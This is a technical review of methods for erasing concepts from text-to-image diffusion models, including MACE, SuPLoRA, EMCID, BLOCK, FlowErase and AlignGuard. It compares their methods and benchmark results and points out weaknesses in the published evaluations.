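The lower figure comes from *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, which introduces a method called SuPLoRA. The paper also tests MACE by erasing different mixtures of objects and celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checking how well the model still draws 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities. MACE erased its targets well in every case, but the side effects grew quickly.

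| Erased | MACE: other objects | MACE: other celebrities | SuPLoRA: other objects | SuPLoRA: other celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87% | 83.87% | 93.38% | 84.63% |
| 20 objects | 79.87% | 81.00% | 82.50% | 83.25% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.25% | 81.62% | 87.00% | 81.63% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.12% | 76.62% | 73.88% | 82.00% |

When MACE erased 20 objects instead of 10, recognition of the objects it should have kept fell by a further 13 percentage points. Erasing ten celebrities along with the original 10 objects lowered it by nearly 12 points, although celebrities' faces have little to do with objects such as pineapples or police vans. The number of concepts erased also means little without knowing what kind they are. Erasing 20 objects lowered recognition of other objects by about 17.5 points from the unedited model's 97.4 per cent, whereas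 erasing 100 celebrities lowered recognition of other celebrities by only about 9 points.

SuPLoRA erases related concepts together. It clusters the erase list by similarity and uses a language model to name each cluster's broader category, or supertype. Jays, macaws and bald eagles form one group under "bird", and all the celebrities come under "person". Each group shares one LoRA adapter, which learns to suppress attention to the erased names, much as in MACE.

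Erasing many members of a category can damage the category itself. After MACE had erased 30 celebrities, for example, the model had trouble drawing an ordinary person. SuPLoRA prevents this with a property of LoRA. The adapter adds BA to a weight matrix, so its effect on an embedding h is BAh. SuPLoRA fixes A in advance so that Ah is close to zero for descriptions of the supertype, and trains only B. Whatever B learns, the adapter then has almost no effect on the word "bird". (The SuPLoRA paper swaps the letters A and B.)

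The developers' tests suggest that this protection matters more than the grouping. When they used one adapter per concept instead, average recognition of the preserved objects and celebrities fell only from 72.94 to 72.50 per cent. Grouping mainly saved space, reducing the adapters from 28.5 to 7 megabytes. When they also dropped the fixed A, recognition fell to 67.81 per cent. It fell to 60.50 per cent when they also left out a second training loss, which trains the network on ordinary denoising of the parts of each picture outside the concept.

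A supertype helps only if it is harmless and the developer wants to keep it. "Person" meets both conditions for a list of celebrities. The supertype of "stabbing" might be "violence", which the developer wants to erase too, and a still broader category such as "action" gives little guidance on what to protect. SuPLoRA's developers met this problem when they erased four sexual terms, and they used an empty prompt in place of a supertype. They acknowledge that the method may work less well when concepts have little in common. Eight of their 30 objects, including the parachute and the totem pole, were alone in their groups, so they could not benefit from sharing an adapter.

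### EMCID: a thousand edited names

The largest number is for EMCID, which *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports can edit up to 1,000 concepts. EMCID changes the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. For each concept, it first looks for an adjustment inside the encoder that gives the source prompt an embedding similar to that of a destination prompt and leads the denoising network to similar noise predictions. A closed-form calculation then writes all the adjustments into several layers of the encoder, while trying to preserve the encoder's response to a large set of ordinary captions.

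Many of these edits are not meant to remove a concept. One makes "US president" produce Joe Biden, and another makes "snowbird" produce the bird that the model already draws for "junco". Xiong and colleagues' benchmark redirects up to 300 object names, each to one of the most similar remaining classes. Of the benchmarks they list, only UCE's artist test has 1,000 concepts, so the headline figure probably refers to artists' names.

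Redirecting a name is easier than removing the model's ability to draw the thing named. After the edit, "snowbird" leads to a junco, but the denoising network, which draws the pictures, can still draw everything it could before. Another description may still produce the old concept, and anyone with the weights can combine the denoising network with an unedited text encoder. MACE, SPEED and ScaPre also change the connection between text and picture and leave most of the denoising network alone, but their edits are inside that network. The MACE paper also tested some alternative wordings. After MACE had erased ten objects, each from a separate model, synonyms still produced the object in 10.5 per cent of images, down from 83.6 per cent.

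### The published counts

The table gives the main results for concepts erased from one model. Arrows show the change from the unedited model. Recognition rates come from different classifiers, so rows from different papers are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Base model | Kind of concept | Number | Erasure | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Celebrities | 100 | Recognised: 96.5 → 4.3% | Other celebrities: 93.9 → 84.6% |
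| SPEED | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Celebrities | 100 | Recognised: 90.2 → 5.9% | Other celebrities: 89.7 → 85.5% |
| MACE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Artists' styles | 100 | CLIPScore for erased styles: 29.6 → 22.6 | CLIPScore for other styles: 28.9 → 28.6 |
| ScaPre | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Artists' styles | 50 | CLIPScore for erased styles: 31.3 → 26.5 | CLIPScore on everyday captions: 31.4 → 30.0 |
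| ScaPre | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | 50 | Recognised: 87.7 → 3.9% | CLIPScore on everyday captions: 31.4 → 29.4 |
| SuPLoRA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Celebrities, objects and sexual terms | 30 + 30 + 4 | 7.5% of celebrities and 4.2% of objects still recognised | Other objects: 97.4 → 65.0% |
| MACE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Sexual terms | 4 | Nudity detections: 743 → 111 | CLIPScore on everyday captions: 31.3 → 29.4 |

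The high numbers all concern celebrities, styles and objects. MACE and SuPLoRA used the same four sexual terms, "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", which are so close in meaning that they amount to one harmful category. ScaPre did better on this category, reducing the detections from 743 to 54, but it also targeted only explicit content. None of these results shows whether the methods can remove violence, hate or self-harm, individually or together.

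Researchers have tested some newer methods on shorter lists of concepts. CeFlune, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, compares the network's activity for a prompt about the concept with its activity for an empty prompt, then retrains only the parts that respond differently. Its main evaluation covers six concepts. Li, Liu and colleagues put more effort into different models and into resistance to attempts to bring a concept back than into long lists. ActErase also looks for activity linked to a concept, but it compares prompts about the concept with unrelated ones.

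It is easier to reach a large count with celebrities, partly because they have distinctive names, as artists do. Erasure also counts as complete once the detector no longer recognises the face, even if the picture shows a similar-looking stranger. To remove a violent scene, however, the edit has to change what is happening in the picture, because replacing the attacker with someone else leaves the scene violent.

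Erasing a long list of concepts may also weaken the erasure of harmful content. When MACE erased only the four sexual terms, the detector found 111 exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. In the SuPLoRA paper's test, MACE erased the same four terms along with 30 celebrities and 30 objects, and the detector found 158. Different groups ran the two tests, so the set-up may explain part of the gap, but both used the same base model, prompts and detection threshold.

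## BLOCK: concept removal in FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two models from 2022. Newer open models make images differently, and some older erasure methods barely work on them. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* introduces BLOCK, a method that works on several of the newer designs. BLOCK removed up to ten concepts one after another from FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and two sizes of Infinity.

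### How the newer models work

In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy latent in stages and then enlarges it. The text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings once, and every cross-attention layer uses the same embeddings. UCE, MACE and SPEED rely on this because they calculate new key and value matrices for embeddings that are known in advance.

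Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each attention layer processes image patches and prompt words together and updates both, so by the middle of the network, a word's embedding also depends on the half-finished image. Both models combine CLIP with a second kind of text encoder, T5, so if a method retrains only CLIP, the prompt can still influence the image through T5.

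These two models also use flow matching instead of noise prediction. During training, the program mixes pure noise x₀ with a picture's latent x₁:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the picture. If one entry is 0.2 in the noise and 1.0 in the picture, it is 0.44 at t = 0.3. The correct prediction for that entry is 0.8 at every t. To draw a new picture, the software starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

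Infinity is an autoregressive model, so it generates an image in steps, each based on the earlier ones, instead of removing noise. It represents the image as binary digits and predicts them for a coarse version first, then for finer ones. Like the older Stable Diffusion models, it receives fixed text embeddings through cross-attention.

### Older methods on newer models

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) considers ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because ESD relies on a fixed noise schedule and Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching. This judgement is based on how the method works, since the paper ran ESD only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

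Other researchers have since run ESD on FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of FLUX, with poor results. In *FlowErase-RL* (2026), ESD reduced nudity detections on the I2P prompts by only 30 per cent, from 602 to 419. It also did poorly on the ten kinds of object from the original ESD experiments. When ESD targeted one object, a classifier recognised both that object and the nine that should have stayed 55 per cent as often as before, so the edit had impaired the target no more than the other objects.

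Erasure was weaker still with a longer list of concepts. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used ESD to erase nudity, ten objects and Van Gogh's style together from FLUX.1 Schnell. Nudity detections fell by 20 per cent, and the objects were still recognisable 85 per cent as often as before. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD had reduced nudity detections by 67 per cent when erasing a similar list of 14 concepts together. Both FLUX tests come from developers of competing methods, but the gap between the two models is large.

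MACE trains its adapters mostly on later denoising steps, which Infinity doesn't have. UCE is easier to transfer, but in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 the text embeddings change from layer to layer, so an edit calculated from the original embedding probably fits the later layers less well.

A larger model may be harder to edit even when the design stays the same. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) report that closed-form edits are weaker on Stable Diffusion XL, which still has a U-Net and cross-attention. Its key and value matrices contain 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they suggest that information about a concept is spread too widely for a small edit to remove. When they tried to erase Van Gogh's style from the larger model, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised it in 86 per cent of images after UCE and 92 per cent after SPEED.

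Their nudity results only partly support this decline. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how much each method reduced the share of images with nudity on I2P.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 41% | 39% |
| SPEED | 28% | 16% |
| RECE | 74% | 62% |
| SPACE | 68% or 96%, depending on strength | 74% |

SPEED and RECE lost some of their effect, but UCE was nearly as good, or as bad, on the larger model.

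SPACE, Novello and Tonello's method, adds to UCE's loss a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. In each of about 1,000 rounds, the program moves the matrix towards a better solution, then shrinks every weight by a fixed amount, setting any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.06 becomes 0. In Stable Diffusion XL, 80 to 90 per cent of the key and value weights end up as zeros, which confines the edit to the rest. Without the penalty, the same procedure left Van Gogh's style largely intact.

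However, the sparse edit also weakens styles it should preserve. After SPACE erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, the classifier recognised his style in 72 per cent of images, down from 100. It recognised Picasso's style in 58 per cent, down from 100, and Warhol's in 74 per cent, down from 98. Part of SPACE's success may therefore come from weakening distinctive styles in general.

### How BLOCK works

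BLOCK replaces the projection layer, which converts the prompt's embeddings to the size the image network requires before they enter it, and leaves the attention layers unchanged. All four models that its developers tested have a projection layer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also have a small network that uses a summary of the whole prompt to adjust the image network throughout, and BLOCK replaces this network too.

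The replacement is a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the original layer's outputs from separate features. Researchers first used transcoders to analyse language models. BLOCK's version has 16 times as many features as the embedding has numbers (16,000 for an embedding of 1,000) and keeps only the 32 most active for each token. Each feature is meant to stand for something specific, so that a developer can disable "Van Gogh" without affecting "painting".

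Training minimises the difference between the transcoder's output and the original layer's output y:

$$L = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\left(\lVert \hat{y}_{32} - y \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lVert \hat{y}_{128} - y \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{unused}} - y \rVert^2\right)$$

The first term measures the error with the usual 32 features, and the second measures it with 128, which encourages the network to spread information over more features. The third uses only features that have been inactive for a long time, to make them useful. The last two terms mainly help preserve the parts of the image that the edit isn't meant to change. On Infinity-2B, a transcoder trained with the first term alone removed styles slightly better than the full version, but the model then drew the correct object in only 60 per cent of images, compared with 90 per cent for the full version.

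The training data consists of prompts and the original layer's outputs for them, so training requires no image generation. The projection layer's transcoder needs only 17,600 prompts.

To remove a concept, BLOCK finds the features that its name activates and replaces what they add to the output. Suppose "Van Gogh" activates feature 5 with strength 2 and feature 9 with strength 4, while an empty prompt activates features 1 and 3 with strength 1 each. BLOCK replaces the output of feature 5 with half the output of feature 1, and the output of feature 9 with a quarter of the output of feature 3. The name then produces 2 × ½ = 1 times the output of feature 1 plus 4 × ¼ = 1 times the output of feature 3, the same as the empty prompt.

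The match is exact only when the name activates its features with those strengths, and the strengths can change with the rest of the prompt. Another word that uses feature 5 will also get the wrong output. BLOCK's precision therefore depends on how well the transcoder separates the concepts.

### Removing a single style or object

BLOCK's developers tested ten styles, including Cubism, Pop Art and Van Gogh, and 20 kinds of object, such as cats, towers and waterfalls, all taken from the erasure benchmark UnlearnCanvas. The benchmark's style classifier, trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, recognised only 2 to 6 per cent of the newer models' styles, so the team instead used LLaVA, a general model that reads images and text. Two human raters both saw the intended style in 89 images, and LLaVA agreed with them on 84.

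The BLOCK paper reports removal accuracy, the share of images in which LLaVA doesn't recognise the erased concept. The table instead gives the share in which LLaVA still recognises the concept, next to the rate for the unedited model.

| Model | Styles: unedited | Styles: UCE | Styles: BLOCK | Objects: unedited | Objects: UCE | Objects: BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62.1% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 94.3% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
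| FLUX.1-dev | 31.8% | 32.6% | 11.4% | 95.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | 95.6% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 23.3% | 14.6% | 96.4% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

Some removal scores are misleading unless compared with the unedited model's. UCE had no measurable effect on styles in FLUX. Its removal accuracy was 67 per cent, but unedited FLUX already fails to show the requested style in 68 per cent of images. LocoEdit, a closed-form method that edits only a few important layers, did no better on FLUX styles.

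BLOCK was clearly more effective than UCE on FLUX and both versions of Infinity. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it left the objects it was meant to remove recognisable twice as often as UCE did, but it did less damage to other objects. LLaVA recognised those in 93 per cent of BLOCK's images and 82 per cent of UCE's. Across the four models, that figure was between 85 and 97 per cent for BLOCK and between 69 and 82 per cent for UCE. Other styles remained about as recognisable as in the unedited models.

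Nudity was the only harmful concept with a similar before-and-after test. On FLUX, BLOCK reduced nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 605 to 153, while UCE reduced them to 173. FID rose from 21.32 to 22.78 with BLOCK and to 30.71 with UCE.

Training the transcoder takes about 11 minutes for Infinity-2B and 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and removing a concept then takes about a second. Such fast removal is possible only for concepts that the transcoder represents well. In the main tests, the training prompts covered the objects and styles that BLOCK later removed. A Stable Diffusion 3.5 transcoder trained on only five of the ten styles had a removal accuracy of 71 per cent for those five and 53 per cent for the others. The second figure is modest, since the unedited model already fails to produce the style in 38 per cent of images. A developer who discovers an unforeseen harmful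 concept may therefore have to train the transcoder again.

### Ten concepts in sequence

UCE applies each new edit to weights that earlier edits have already disturbed. BLOCK only marks more features for redirection, so according to its paper, removing ten concepts one by one is equivalent to removing them together. This is nearly right, but if two concepts share a feature, the feature's new output can be scaled correctly for only one of them.

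The team removed one to ten styles, and separately one to ten objects, from each model. They scored each method by averaging its removal accuracy and the recognition rate for everything that should have stayed. After removing ten objects in sequence, BLOCK still scored above 70 per cent on all four models. UCE and LocoEdit each lost 15 to 20 points on FLUX, and LocoEdit lost more than 30 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B.

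The combined score averages removal accuracy and retention, so it doesn't show which of them has fallen. On FLUX with one object removed, BLOCK scores 80, from a removal accuracy of 93 per cent and an average retention of 67 per cent, which is low because FLUX is poor at styles to begin with. A fall to 70 could mean that retention had dropped to 47 per cent with removal unchanged, or that removal had dropped to 73 per cent with retention unchanged. These are very different outcomes for a developer, and the results for longer lists don't distinguish between them.

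The style score is hardly usable on FLUX. The unedited model would get 66 because it often fails to draw the style, and BLOCK gets 77 with one style removed. The test also had only ten styles, so after ten removals no other style was left to check for damage.

BLOCK may well be able to remove more than ten concepts. A one-token name activates 32 of the many thousands of features, so ten such names activate at most 320. But nobody has published a test of a longer list, and similar concepts would share features.

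### Whether the edit is permanent

The BLOCK paper describes the edit as permanent and non-removable, even if a user has the weights. This is true in the sense that deleting the transcoder cuts off the text that guides the image network, whereas a model still runs after a user deletes its safety checker. But the paper's overview of methods also classes ESD, UCE and MACE as permanent, so BLOCK has no special advantage in this respect over other edits to the weights.

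The team tested resistance only with prompts designed to bring back removed content. These succeeded in 12 to 37 per cent of cases, less often than against UCE. The team didn't test whether further training or putting the original layer back would restore a concept. The unedited versions of all four models are public, and BLOCK leaves nearly all the other weights unchanged. The claim that removal is permanent is therefore plausible only for a model whose developer never released the original, and even then further training might restore the concept.

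### Rewards and distillation on FLUX

FlowErase-RL trains the image network itself with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning first used for language models. The model generates several images for the same prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the images with above-average rewards more likely. This training doesn't require examples of correct images.

For nudity, the reward is a detector's "neutral" score minus twice its "sensitive" score, plus the CLIP similarity between the image and a version of the prompt without nudity. If the similarity is 0.3, an image with a neutral score of 0.9 and a sensitive score of 0.1 gets 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0, and one with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 gets −1.1. For objects and styles, the reward is just the similarity to the prompt without the concept.

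A second reward, used on unrelated prompts, protects the concepts that aren't being removed. It favours images that match the prompt and stay close to a reference picture. Training spends more time on this reward when erasure is going well.

Nudity detections on FLUX.1 Schnell fell from 602 to 53. Erasure remained strong when *FlowErase-RL* targeted several objects at once, but the side effects grew. The table gives recognition as a percentage of the rate before the edit.

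| Objects erased | Other objects | Erased objects | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 31.22 | 43.55 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 31.93 | 38.85 |
| 3 | 91.5% | 1.2% | 30.94 | 45.63 |
| 5 | 71.3% | 4.3% | 30.34 | 50.50 |
| 10 | Not measured | 5.5% | 30.26 | 75.07 |

With five objects erased, the model lost more than a quarter of its ability to draw the others, although CLIPScore on everyday captions barely changed. Methods don't necessarily transfer back to older models either. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FlowErase-RL cut nudity detections from 743 to 29, but FID rose from 34.86 to 56.38 and CLIPScore fell from 33.11 to 28.35.

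FlowErase-OPD tries to prevent the interference by training on each concept separately first. Sun and colleagues used FlowErase-RL to make 12 teacher models, each with one concept erased, and then trained a single LoRA adapter to imitate all of them. The model with the adapter, called the student, starts generating an image from a prompt about one concept. At each step, the loss is the squared difference between the student's update and the update that the concept's teacher would make to the same half-finished image. For everyday captions, the original model is the teacher. Concepts that are harder for the student to learn get more training time.

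The resulting model had 66 nudity detections, nearly as few as the teacher that had erased only nudity. The ten erased objects were recognisable 0.6 per cent as often as before. On everyday captions, the model's FID was 42.05 and its CLIPScore was 31.25, both close to the unedited model's. Erasing all 12 concepts directly with FlowErase-RL left 168 nudity detections and raised FID on the object test to 75.07.

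All ten objects in Sun and colleagues' test were on the erase list, so they didn't measure how well the model still drew other specific objects, where FlowErase-RL's damage had first appeared. Their results for 3, 5 and 12 concepts hardly differ, but the erasure figure for 12 is identical to the one for nudity, so this comparison probably measures only nudity erasure.

The same approach worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD models as teachers. The student had 356 nudity detections after being trained to erase 12 concepts, while the ESD model for nudity alone had 357. HyperErase had reached almost the same figure with 14 concepts, but it needs a new adapter for every prompt, whereas FlowErase-OPD produces one adapter for the whole list. A developer can merge that adapter into the model's weights before publishing them.

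## AlignGuard: preference training against 723 harmful concepts

AlignGuard trains a model to prefer safe images to unsafe ones, using examples that cover 723 harmful concepts. In its developers' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the share of flagged images from 51 to 7 per cent, while pictures from everyday captions changed little. The results suggest that the model learned to avoid harmful-looking images in general rather than each concept separately.

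Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first published the method in *SafetyDPO* and renamed it AlignGuard before presenting it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025. They released the training data and aligned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL.

### Pairs of prompts and images

The training data, CoProV2, uses the same 723 concepts as Latent Guard's dataset, CoPro. The concepts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. CoPro's prompts were too mild for this purpose, so Liu and colleagues had another language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, write new captions of up to 15 words. They told it to use the exact term for the concept and the offensive reading of any ambiguous word. With these captions, the share of flagged images rose from 23 to 43 per cent.

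The language model then rewrites each caption without the harmful content. A caption about two men fighting in a street might become one about two men dancing there. The image model being aligned generates an image from each caption. The training program treats the image from the rewritten caption as the better one, so nobody has to label anything by hand. CoProV2 has 23,690 such pairs, with 15,690 for training (about 22 per concept) and 8,000 for testing.

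The two pictures in a pair can differ in more than the harmful content. The rewriting instructions call for a very positive sentence, which may even mean the opposite of the original. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* that replacing unsafe words in a prompt often changed unrelated parts of the picture. AlignGuard's pairs may therefore also teach the model to prefer smiling faces or brighter scenes.

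### The preference loss

DPO starts from a simple model of choice. Each image x has a reward r(x), and the probability that a judge prefers x⁺ to x⁻ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\bigl(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Training should increase the reward without moving the model too far from the original, or reference, model. The best compromise makes each image more or less probable than before according to its reward:

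$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(p\*(x)/p_ref(x)) plus a constant, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The program can therefore replace the rewards with the model's own probabilities and train on the pairs without a separate reward model.

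Diffusion models don't provide the probability of a finished picture, so the image version of DPO uses the denoising error instead. The program adds noise to a picture and measures how well the model predicts that noise. A lower error counts as a higher probability. If Δ(x, p) is the trained model's error on image x with prompt p minus the reference model's error, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, p) = -\log \sigma\bigl(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^+, p) - \Delta(x^-, p)]\bigr)$$

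Liu and colleagues set β to 5,000. Before training, both differences are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training lowers the error on the safe image by 0.0001 and raises the error on the unsafe image by the same amount, the bracket is −0.0002. Multiplying by −5,000 gives 1, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. If the two errors had moved the other way, the loss would be 1.31. A bracket of −0.001 brings the loss below 0.01, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little further effect.

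The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so DPO can damage a model while the loss improves. For example, a model whose error rises by 0.0001 on the safe image and by 0.0003 on the unsafe one also has a loss of 0.31, although it has become worse at both.

AlignGuard adds together two versions of this loss. Both prefer the safe image x^S to the unsafe image x^U, but the first uses the unsafe prompt p^U and the second the safe prompt p^S:

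$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)$$

The first term teaches the model to ignore the harmful part of a request. On its own, it would also teach the model to disobey prompts, so Liu and colleagues added the second, in which the preferred picture is the one the prompt describes. However, the safe picture is the preferred one in both terms, so the model can satisfy both by avoiding anything resembling the unsafe pictures, whatever the prompt.

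The second term improved safety as well as quality. Without it, CLIPScore on everyday captions fell from 32.32 to 30.78, and IP on the CoProV2 test prompts rose from 0.07 to 0.16. Preserving the model's abilities alone wouldn't be expected to lower IP, but also pushing the model away from unsafe images under harmless prompts would explain the effect.

Liu and colleagues also tried preferred images other than the paired safe image. One was a black square, the nearest equivalent to a language model's usual refusal of an unsafe request. It gave an IP of 0.21 and raised FID to 85.38. A warning sign placed over the unsafe picture gave an IP of 0.16 and an FID of 70.01. The paired safe image gave an IP of 0.07 and an FID of 70.96, and it often keeps the layout of the picture the model would otherwise have drawn, such as a person's pose.

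### Seven experts and one adapter

The results got worse as Liu and colleagues added concepts to a single training run. They suggest this is because telling harmful scenes from harmless ones requires too much understanding of context. So they train a separate rank-4 LoRA adapter, which they call a safety expert, for each of the seven categories. On one graphics card, each expert takes about two hours to train for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for the XL version.

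Using all seven experts at once makes them interfere with one another, so the last step, Co-Merge, builds a single adapter from parts of them. The experts all have the same arrangement of neurons. Co-Merge runs 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, through the model with one expert loaded at a time. For each prompt and neuron position, it records which expert's neuron has the largest absolute activation. The merged adapter takes each neuron from the expert that came first most often in that position.

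Here is an invented example with three experts, five prompts and a single position:

| Prompt | Violence expert | Sexual expert | Hate expert | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Violence |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Violence |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Sexual |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Violence |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | Hate |

The violence expert has the highest activation three times, so Co-Merge copies its neuron. Comparing average activations would have selected the hate expert instead, because one extreme value raises its average to 0.92, against 0.52 for the violence expert. Co-Merge discards six of the seven candidate neurons at every position, so the merged adapter is as small as a single expert.

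Simpler ways of merging did worse on at least one measure. Averaging the experts' weights preserved the model almost perfectly, with a CLIPScore of 33.40, but IP was 0.14. Adding the experts' weights destroyed the model, with a CLIPScore of 4.80. TIES, which resolves conflicts between adapters before combining them, had an IP of 0.09, close to Co-Merge's, but its CLIPScore was 28.85. Co-Merge also needs very few prompts. With ten instead of 100, its IP was 0.08 and its CLIPScore was a point higher.

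### Results on three models

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with SLD, ESD-u and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They gave those three methods the seven category names as concepts to remove. The table shows IP on the CoProV2 test prompts and on two sets written by people, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. It also shows FID and CLIPScore for everyday captions.

| Model | Method | IP, CoProV2 | IP, I2P | IP, Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
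|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| 1.5 | SLD | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| 1.5 | ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| 1.5 | UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| 1.5 | AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| 2.1 | None | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 70.45 | 34.99 |
| 2.1 | AlignGuard | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 71.99 | 34.13 |
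| XL | None | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 68.90 | 35.60 |
| XL | AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 75.20 | 34.67 |

An IP of 0.07 is about as low as this measure can usefully go, since the same detectors flag 6 per cent of images from harmless captions. AlignGuard's lead is larger on CoProV2, whose prompts come from the same language model as AlignGuard's training data, than on prompts written by people. The comparison with SLD also depends on which SLD setting is used. Liu and colleagues used the medium setting. In SLD's original tests, the strongest setting reached 0.09 on I2P, slightly below AlignGuard's 0.11, but it reduced image quality more.

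The differences in quality are mostly small. Only Stable Diffusion XL had a clear rise in FID, from 68.90 to 75.20. Its images also became slightly less varied, with the average LPIPS difference between outputs falling from 0.62 to 0.59. Variety didn't change in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Liu and colleagues also asked 23 volunteers to rate images from 35 unsafe and 35 safe prompts on a five-point scale. The volunteers agreed more often that images were free of offensive content when they came from AlignGuard than when they came from the other methods. For the safe prompts, they rated how well each image matched its prompt, and AlignGuard scored slightly higher than the unaligned model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the visually pleasing safe images in the training data, which would mean that the training also changed how harmless images look.

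A developer can trade image quality for safety by raising the rank of the adapters. Going from rank 2 to rank 16 lowered the IP from 0.08 to 0.03 but raised the FID from 68.68 to 77.67.

Two other tests are harder to reconcile with the main results. In the first, which varies β, IP on CoProV2 was 0.16 at the standard value of 5,000, more than twice the 0.07 in the table above. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used one adapter trained on all the categories together, for which they report the same average of 0.16. But that average also looks wrong, because the adapter's IP in the seven categories ranges from 0.16 to 0.22 and should average about 0.20.

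The second test varies the amount of training data.

| Share of training data | IP, CoProV2 | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that AlignGuard benefits from more data, but IP got worse as the training data increased from 10 to 50 per cent of the full set, then improved sharply. CLIPScore stayed near 27 for all three smaller sets and rose by five points with the full set. This suggests that the full run differed in some other way, or that results vary a lot between training runs. They report only one result for each amount of data, so we can't tell which.

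### The claim of seven times more concepts

Liu and colleagues claim that AlignGuard removes seven times more harmful concepts than earlier methods, based on a comparison of its 723 training concepts with UCE's limit of about 100 artists. As further evidence, they applied the other methods to all 723 concepts.

| Method | Concepts given | IP, CoProV2 | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 7 category names | 0.27 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
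| SLD | 723 names | 0.28 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 7 category names | 0.22 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD-u | 723 names | 0.10 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 7 category names | 0.33 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| UCE | 723 names | 0.02 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | 723, as pairs of images | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

UCE and ESD-u collapsed, but SLD did not, and its CLIPScore with 723 names was slightly higher than AlignGuard's. Liu and colleagues write in the main text that all the baselines collapsed, but they acknowledge in the supplement that SLD was more stable. SLD's stability doesn't mean that it handles 723 concepts. If the researchers joined the names into one text, as SLD normally does, the text encoder's 77-token limit would have cut off most of them, which would explain why the longer list hardly changed the result.

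Liu and colleagues didn't test MACE, which was the strongest method for long lists when they first published and so the most likely to have coped with theirs. They argue that MACE can only erase things that occupy a definite area of the picture, because it trains with segmentation masks. This is a fair objection for a concept such as harassment, but not for weapons or wounds. They didn't test SPEED or ScaPre either, so the comparison doesn't show how AlignGuard performs against the best closed-form methods.

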